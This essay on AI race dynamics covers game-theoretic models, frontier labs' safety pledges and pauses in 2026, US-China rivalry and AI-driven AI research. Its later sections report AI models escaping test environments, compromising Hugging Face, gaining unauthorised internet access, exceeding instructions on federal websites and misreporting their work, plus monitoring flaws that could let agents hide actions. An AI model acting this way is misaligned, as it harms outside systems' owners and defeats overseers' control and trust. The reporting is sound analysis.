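More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, since each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Once the number of firms passes the critical number, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

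Economists disagree about whether each additional firm makes matters worse. Polborn, one of the three, found in an earlier model of his own, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that additional competitors reduce recklessness. In that model, the most reckless player alone determines which activity levels can be an equilibrium.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from rivalry between labs. Each lab in Gan's model chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but delay gives safety research time to catch up, and a catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of them all. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, roughly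 the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, to be worthwhile for a lab.

If a common rule moves all labs together, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which they discount future income, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For a lab that decides alone, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's lead changes the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term is N times r because one of three labs, by delaying alone, removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, while the delay costs it just as much income. The other term is the ground it would lose to its rivals. With three labs, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times what a common rule requires.

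In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The probability is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. If the three labs follow a common rule, they take 69 months and the probability is 6%.

Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The prize's importance in the result is therefore partly due to these choices. If the assumed probability is 25% instead, a lab that decides alone requires 6.9 times as much from a month's delay as a common rule does, down from 33 times. The gap between racing and coordination falls from 69 percentage points to 21, which is still large.

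The effect of an extra competitor depends on what it brings to the race. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it takes a share of a fixed pool of resources, while in Gan's it adds its own computers. Gan's main version also holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, regardless of the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. The models therefore don't establish a general rule that fewer firms are safer. In these models, though, a developer with a rival has a reason to hurry that a lone developer lacks.

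### A dilemma or a matter of trust

Like the two fish farms, rivals in a race to AGI may be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a deliberately simple model to work out when the race is one game and when it is the other.

In one model, two countries each choose to hold back or to accelerate. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the one that holds back has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. The table gives one country's expected payoff when A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

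| Its own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Hold back | 7 | 5 |
| Hold back | Accelerate | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

At c = 1, the country does better by accelerating whether or not its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At c = 3, it does better by holding back if its rival holds back, so this is an assurance game. The boundary is at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), the increase in a country's expected prize if it accelerates while its rival holds back. Here the boundary is 2.

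Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium no matter how large c is. If its rival accelerates, a country bears c whatever it does, so a larger c gives it no reason to hold back alone. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country creates the whole risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second reckless country added to the risk.

In a model where the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, greater danger can end the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the chance of disaster grows with the gap between that knowledge and the more capable firm's technology. If the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is.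 The firm in front determines the risk, so when the danger is great enough it prefers to pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. More patient firms and faster safety research make pacing easier to sustain, but even safety research that almost matches the top speed of development does not rule out racing.

Either racing or restraint can be stable in the RAND model whenever c is above the boundary, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model at intermediate levels of danger. The outcome then depends on what each side expects of the other. Repeated choices make restraint easier to sustain, as they did with the two fish farms. Suppose the countries in the RAND model choose again in every round until AGI arrives, each will accelerate for good once the other has done so, and their other income doesn't depend on their choices. With the payoffs above and c = 1, a country that cheats gains an expected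 2 if AGI arrives in that round, but loses 1 no matter when AGI arrives. Holding back is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that AGI arrives in the current round is below one-half. The threat of retaliation is weakest near the finish, when little time remains to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues keep the chance of arrival constant, so their model does not show restraint breaking down as AGI approaches. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar effect in a model where checking on rivals' research slows the race during development but makes the final stage unstable.

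Retaliation requires each side to notice when the other has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, ignorance is safest. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how much safety to give up, but not to reward or punish a rival. Developers who watch one another for years are closer to a model with repeated choices. Abraham and colleagues mention work by Han and co-authors on whether rewards, punishments and sanctions among competitors can promote cooperation.

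### One firm's restraint

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one company can get its competitors to slow down by credibly committing to move more cautiously, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the company could quietly speed up again.

Gan finds a much weaker effect. When one of three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. With Gan's main numbers, rivals don't respond to a small cut by one lab. With other numbers, they slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if the prize is small.

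The direction of the response is thus uncertain, but restraint could still be worthwhile given Gan's result. A fall of 18 percentage points would be an enormous benefit if the numbers were right. However, a lab that holds back lowers its own odds of winning the prize, which is why Gan doubts that labs would keep a voluntary pledge on speed.

### What the results assume

Most of these models assume that being first is worth much more than being second. If leads matter less, the pressure to cut corners is weaker. Halving κ in Gan's model, so that each month of lead has half the effect on the odds, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. If latecomers could copy the leader cheaply and avoid its mistakes, coming second might even be better, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues leave for later work.

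The assumption that a disaster harms everyone gives rivals a common interest in restraint, and without it the RAND model would have no assurance game. But it also removes the advantage of staying out of the race, as in the example of the firm that expects −2 from winning and −6 from losing.

Most of the models also assume that labs must slow down to be safer. Gan's results suggest that relaxing this assumption might reduce the risk less than one would expect. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't change their speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, it falls only to 66%.

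### When competition rewards safety

Competition may also reward safety over speed. If customers prefer safe products, or courts make careless firms pay damages, a firm may gain an advantage by taking more care than its rivals. The rivals must then match it, which raises standards. People who expect this call it a race to the top.

A small change to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how strong the reward has to be. In the earlier example, five bitter enemies chose a safety level of 0.4. If customers' trust restores half of what each team's precautions take from its score, cutting a corner gains a team only half as much, and the equilibrium safety level doubles to 0.8. The probability of disaster then falls from 60% to 20%. If trust restores 60% of the loss, all five teams choose complete safety, even though precautions still lower their scores.

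Civil aviation has many of the conditions for a race to the top. Crashes are public, investigators look for their causes, and the victims are the airlines' own customers. Regulators must also approve a new aircraft before it carries passengers, so a manufacturer cannot reach the market first by skipping the tests. Competition can still cause harm. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from a competing Airbus model, and two crashes killed 346 people before regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft in 2019. But the crashes killed a small fraction of all passengers and left the airlines and regulators able to correct the mistake.

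The argument applies best where failures are frequent enough to learn from, the buyer suffers the harm, and people can trace the harm to the firm responsible. It therefore gives good reason to expect AI companies to compete on reliability, since a business that relies on a model will notice if the model deletes files. Small accidents might also discourage haste. Abraham and colleagues point out that such accidents could provoke a public backlash that stalls development and makes the firm that rushed lose its advantage.

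The argument is much weaker for a rare catastrophe that falls mainly on people who never bought the product. Customers cannot compare two companies' records on a disaster that has not happened, and afterwards it may be too late to switch. Some precautions, such as better tests for whether a model follows instructions, both attract customers and help prevent a catastrophe. Others, such as a six-month delay to look for dangers that customers would never encounter, bring a company little business. States that race for military advantage may have no customers to please.

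Liability could fill part of this gap because it makes the responsible firm bear a cost that its rivals do not. In the earlier example, winning was worth −2 to the firm and a rival's victory −6. If the firm expected to lose a further 8 for any catastrophe it caused, winning would be worth −2 − 0.6 × 8 = −6.8, and it would no longer want to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The design matters because a firm cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, and there may be no court left to order payment. To be deterred, the firm has to bear the cost beforehand, for example through an insurance premium that rises with the danger.

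## Whether AI developers and states are in such a race

The models show what rivals would do if being first were worth a great deal, but not whether AI developers and governments are in such a race. Their conduct offers some evidence. In such a race, a developer should give up expensive precautions that its rivals don't share. If it instead accepts a costly delay while its rivals carry on, either the pressure is weaker than the models assume or something else outweighs it. Both kinds of conduct occurred in 2026.

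### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, and it required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic said, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready in time.

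Anthropic dropped the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, or coordination trap. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast the whole industry moved, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to carry out research on safety. Anthropic now lists safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

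Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

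Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race against even one careless competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities were public, the leader had the least room for safety if its lead was narrow, so Anthropic has promised to delay only in the easier cases. The second promise suits an assurance game, since the company offers to be careful if it can see that everyone else is. But a single secretive developer could withhold the evidence the offer depends on.

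In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but rivals can't count on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, retains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The change is good evidence that the managers of one leading company expected restraint to put it at a competitive disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that this had already happened, since Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Earlier versions had also warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic (2026) also attributes the change to inconclusive tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that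 the risk was high. Some safeguards were also beyond the reach of any single company. For example, RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, mentions a further justification. Under the old rules, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A strict commitment can therefore discourage a company from looking for the dangers that would trigger it.

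The policy also produced some of the competition to improve safety that Anthropic had hoped for. Within months of its first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later built comparable filters to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reports that the burden of its own safeguards at that level was manageable. It doubted that competitors would copy a much more burdensome precaution.

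### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models for such a reason.

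OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and product work continued, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said the cost and the delay to its research were great. Its new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By comparison, experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for such a company.

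OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not join the pause. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the companies were slowing some releases, "but neither is stopping". Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, through an internet connection they were not supposed to have. Anthropic reported in a 31 August post on its alignment and security work that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

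Both companies had private reasons to do some of this. A developer whose models break into other people's systems has to repair its own security, whatever its rivals do. Both also risked losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans. A shortage of willing researchers is a form of correcting feedback, though a weak one if the most cautious leave and others replace them.

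These reasons don't fully explain why OpenAI kept its largest run on hold after the two-week pause had ended. In the most extreme version of a race, a firm would not have given its rivals that time. The hold suggests OpenAI thought a few weeks' lead mattered less than the danger of another incident, but it isn't evidence that the company would accept a year's delay.

### The September pause and the shelved model

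OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links it to OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September, hours before the halt, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. The agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, found keys for developers at the Department of Education in one case and reposted public information from the financial regulator in another. Officials said the agents had not obtained any non-public information.

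Training resumed on 1 October, six days after that disclosure. In the meantime, OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the agents' findings. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws before resuming training.

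Outsiders had little say in when the pause ended. On 22 October two safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A company that judges its own repairs can end a pause because waiting has become expensive, and a rival cannot tell whether it did.

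Meanwhile, competitors kept selling new products. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic released one model on 28 September and another on 7 October, and that Google announced a workplace agent on 8 October. OpenAI itself began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface on 7 October. A halt in training doesn't immediately reduce sales, because the company can still sell models it has already trained.

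In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it reported its work to users. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update, depending on the planned October date.

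This delay is the weakest evidence of restraint. Businesses do not want an AI model that handles their files to exceed its instructions and misdescribe the result, so a purely commercial company might also have held the model back. OpenAI released the successor two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and said it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The delay improved the product as well as its safety, as one would expect when customers can see the failure.

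### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision of 30 November is a better test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had postponed pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, for its next flagship by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports him saying that no safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

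No accident forced the delay, so it comes closest to a sacrifice that Anthropic chose to make alone. But smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would recover part of the lost time, and the company could afford to wait because it had just raised $81.3 billion from its share sale. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Making such a proposal is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay, and if rivals use the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic may hesitate to delay again.

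Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. In a September essay, he called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay while their companies kept releasing products, as one would expect of firms in a coordination trap.

Leading firms that want to protect their position would also be expected to support a slowdown. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a slowdown could entrench the largest developers just as others try to catch up, and some critics called the chief executives' informal agreement a cartel. The executives' statements alone cannot settle which motive is stronger. Better evidence would be whether they support rules that burden the leaders more than the followers, such as strict checks that apply only to the most capable models.

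### One race between states, or several contests

Governments have different aims from companies, and people who speak of "the AI race" between the United States and China often treat at least four contests as one.

The United States and China are competing to make or control the hardware AI depends on. The American government has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, though it has both tightened and loosened the rules. China subsidises its own chip industry. Each country is partly trying to set the other back, but a country can build a better chip factory without making it less safe.

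Speed conflicts more directly with safety in military use. A commander who fears that the enemy's systems will react faster has a reason to shorten testing or give people less time to approve an attack. Wider use of AI in the economy, by contrast, has no end point that one country must reach first. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI agents and smart devices through industry and daily life, but an efficient Chinese factory doesn't prevent an American one from becoming efficient too.

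Only the contest to build AGI first closely resembles the race models, and only if the winner gains a large and lasting advantage. The American government's July 2025 AI plan was titled "Winning the Race". Analysts disagree about how far China's leaders share the aim of reaching AGI first, since their published plans put more weight on applications. A country can be ahead in one contest and behind in another, and a policy that suits one contest may be harmful in another. For example, a government that treats factory software as a winner-take-all contest will accept risks in pursuit of a lasting lead that no country can win there.

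In September 2026, President Trump cited China as his reason for refusing to slow AI development. He said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that "we're leading China by a lot". That same week, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers. If the lead is as large as he claimed, the case for haste is weaker, and a large lead is one of the situations in which Anthropic promises delay. Trump treated the lead as something to preserve rather than as time to take precautions.

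### Objections to the phrase "arms race"

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre rejected the term "arms race" for AI in "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory" (2021). Scholars of international relations usually reserve the term for rivals that build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. Military spending on AI was far too low to fit that definition when he wrote, and he put American spending on it at less than 1% of the defence budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or computer networks than a missile, so countries will adopt it for many reasons unrelated to rivalry.

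Scharre's spending figures are now old, and he disputes the label "arms race" more than the danger. He warned that competing militaries might skimp on testing, and that automation could speed up combat until people lost control of it. Neither requires an arms race in the technical sense. Two armies with modest AI budgets could each deploy an unreliable system because they feared that the other would do so first.

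Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two researchers at Cambridge, were more concerned with the effects of describing AI development as a race. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), they distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of running one. Talk of victory encourages haste, casts foreign researchers as opponents, and makes it harder to discuss how everyone might share the benefits. It can also persuade governments to start a race. If one country speeds up because it believes, even mistakenly, that its rival is racing, the rival sees this and speeds up as well. That appears to confirm the first country's belief, creating reinforcing feedback.

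If the two governments are in an assurance game, language that leads each to expect the worst can make both rush when they would otherwise have held back. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will compete because of what they stand to gain or lose, whatever words are used. Nobody knows which game they are playing, so careless use of the word "race" carries some risk and has little benefit.

### The missile gap

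In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and their leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of producing missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

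Satellite photographs then reduced the estimate, and in September 1961 the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on American nuclear planning, later wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the true number was four. The United States had about forty at the time, so the gap was in its favour.

The correction did not stop the build-up. Kennedy had speeded up missile programmes early in 1961, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 his government publicly announced that it was well ahead. The next year Khrushchev placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the Soviet Union's weaker position, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles of its own. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in a 1967 speech that with better information about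 Soviet plans the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He described a process of action and reaction in which each side responded to what the other might build.

The false estimate was one cause among several. The two countries were real enemies, the Air Force wanted even more missiles, and a president who had campaigned on the gap would have found it awkward to cut the programme. The Soviet Union would probably have built a large force anyway. The case is good evidence that a mistaken belief can enlarge and speed up a race, but weaker evidence that it can start one. It also qualifies the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, because by the time the Americans learned this, they had factories, budgets and political promises that depended on continuing the programme.

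Estimates of AI rivals' progress are open to similar errors. Khrushchev exaggerated because he was weak, and a company or state that is behind may overstate its progress to impress investors or deter opponents. Officials and companies that want more money may exaggerate a rival's progress. Estimates can also be too low, so the remedy is to measure progress better rather than assume that every reported threat is false.

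### "If we stop, someone worse will lead"

Companies and governments both use a moral version of the race argument. They say they would prefer everyone to slow down, but that if they stop, someone less responsible will take the lead. Anthropic relied on this argument when it rewrote its policy, and American politicians make it about China.

The argument can be valid. Suppose a careful developer would cause a catastrophe with probability 10% if it led, and a careless rival with probability 20%. If the careful developer stops, the risk is 20%. If it stays and has an even chance of leading, the average is 15%. But its presence may also make the rival hurry. If the extra competition adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the careful developer makes the world less safe by staying. In general, staying lowers the risk only if

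a < q(R − C),

where a is the risk that the extra competition adds, q is the careful developer's chance of leading, and R and C are the risks under the reckless and the careful leader.

The argument against pausing may fail because the careful developer has little chance of leading, or because it is no more careful than its rival once it is under pressure. Even if it leads, it gets little safety from being ahead if it never slows down for safety. The argument also applies only to long delays, since a two-week pause doesn't hand the lead to a competitor who is six months behind.

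The argument for staying in a race because one's rivals are less careful becomes dangerous when everyone uses it. Suppose two developers are equally careful and equally likely to lead if both compete, and either would cause a catastrophe with probability 15% if it led. Each believes that its own figure is 10% and the other's is 20%. If competition between them adds 4 percentage points to the risk, each calculates that staying lowers the risk from 20% to 19%. Both stay, and the true risk rises from 15% to 19%. Both can make this mistake honestly, because people usually know their own good intentions better than their rivals'. American and Chinese officials could make the same mistake about each other.

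The argument justifies continuing only while others would continue, so those who accept it also have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei accepts this, and wrote in November that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". Trump, however, says fears about AI are overblown. If he believes that, he would have little reason to slow down even if China did.

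## AI research that speeds up AI research

The race models' assumption about the value of being first would hold if a lead in AI helped its holder extend that lead. The most direct way it could do so is through research, with better AI doing more of the work of building the next AI. People call this recursive self-improvement, but use the term in several senses. Some mean any feedback from a model's abilities to those of its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help, a point Anthropic says it has not reached. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether AI could cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of computing power.

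### The growth condition

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let R be the amount of research effort. In a standard economic model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues take as their starting point, A grows at a rate proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

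Now suppose AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to A, because more efficient algorithms let the same computers do more work. Replacing R with A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows how many months each doubling of A takes if the first takes 12.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
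| λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 | 12 | 14.8 | 27.6 | 78 |
| λ = 0.9, β = 0.6 | 12 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

In the first case, AI does all the research, but progress slows down. The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this possibility in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In the second case, the doublings become so short that infinitely many would fit into about 64 months. Nothing physical can grow like that, so λ, β or the link between A and research effort would have to change before then.

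### How one slow task limits the rest

Research may not speed up as much as AI does if part of the work stays slow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 90 of them for programming and analysis and 10 for human review. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours and goes 9.2 times as fast. Even an AI that finished its part instantly could not make the project go more than ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck.

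Experiments may be a harder limit, because they need computers as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If AI proposes a thousand good experiments but there are only enough chips for ten, the other 990 cannot be run until more chips are available. Choosing the ten more carefully would help, but nobody knows how far better choices can replace more computing. One attempt to estimate this from the prices of labour and computing was inconclusive.

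AI may also use up the easy improvements. If a program already runs at half the maximum speed its chips allow, research can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and starts from the observation that agents have so far taken the low-hanging fruit.

Two tests show how much AI speed-ups depend on the code the AI starts with. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The safety evaluator METR set a similar task using code from a public contest, which people had already made many times faster. The Decoder reports that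 six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing, added only small improvements. Anthropic warns against reading its 52-fold figure as a real-world gain, since the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

### What the developers report

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"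 section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites evidence that people answer such surveys inaccurately. But it also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job, though Claude's judgement is improving. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The best model of November 2025 scored 51%. Selecting moments when researchers had made mistakes favoured the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

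In September, Anthropic published a broader measure that rated its research and development work on a scale from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did large parts of more than 90% of it. No area Anthropic measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders cannot check.

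The 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of speed. If that work had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The work in which Claude assists would add to that speed-up, but Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

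OpenAI's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part began when staff gained access to the future GPT-6 Astra. But spending is an input to research, and the writer Ramez Naam, in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

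The gap also appears outside the AI companies. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Under Amdahl's law, this would happen if coding were a little over a third of the work behind a release and the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it with users, took about as long as before.

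The best evidence of faster progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Anthropic, using METR's measurements, says this length now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. At that rate it grows eightfold a year instead of about 3.3-fold. METR's main measure requires the AI to succeed only half the time, but the trend looks the same at 80%. AI research may not have caused the faster doubling, because developers were also buying much more computing power and hiring more people.

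### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

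Between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, as the poll suggests, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. To meet the 15% condition, they would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop gain of about 0.6. That is too low for the loop to run away, but if the gain stayed constant, the loop would still multiply growth from other sources by 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

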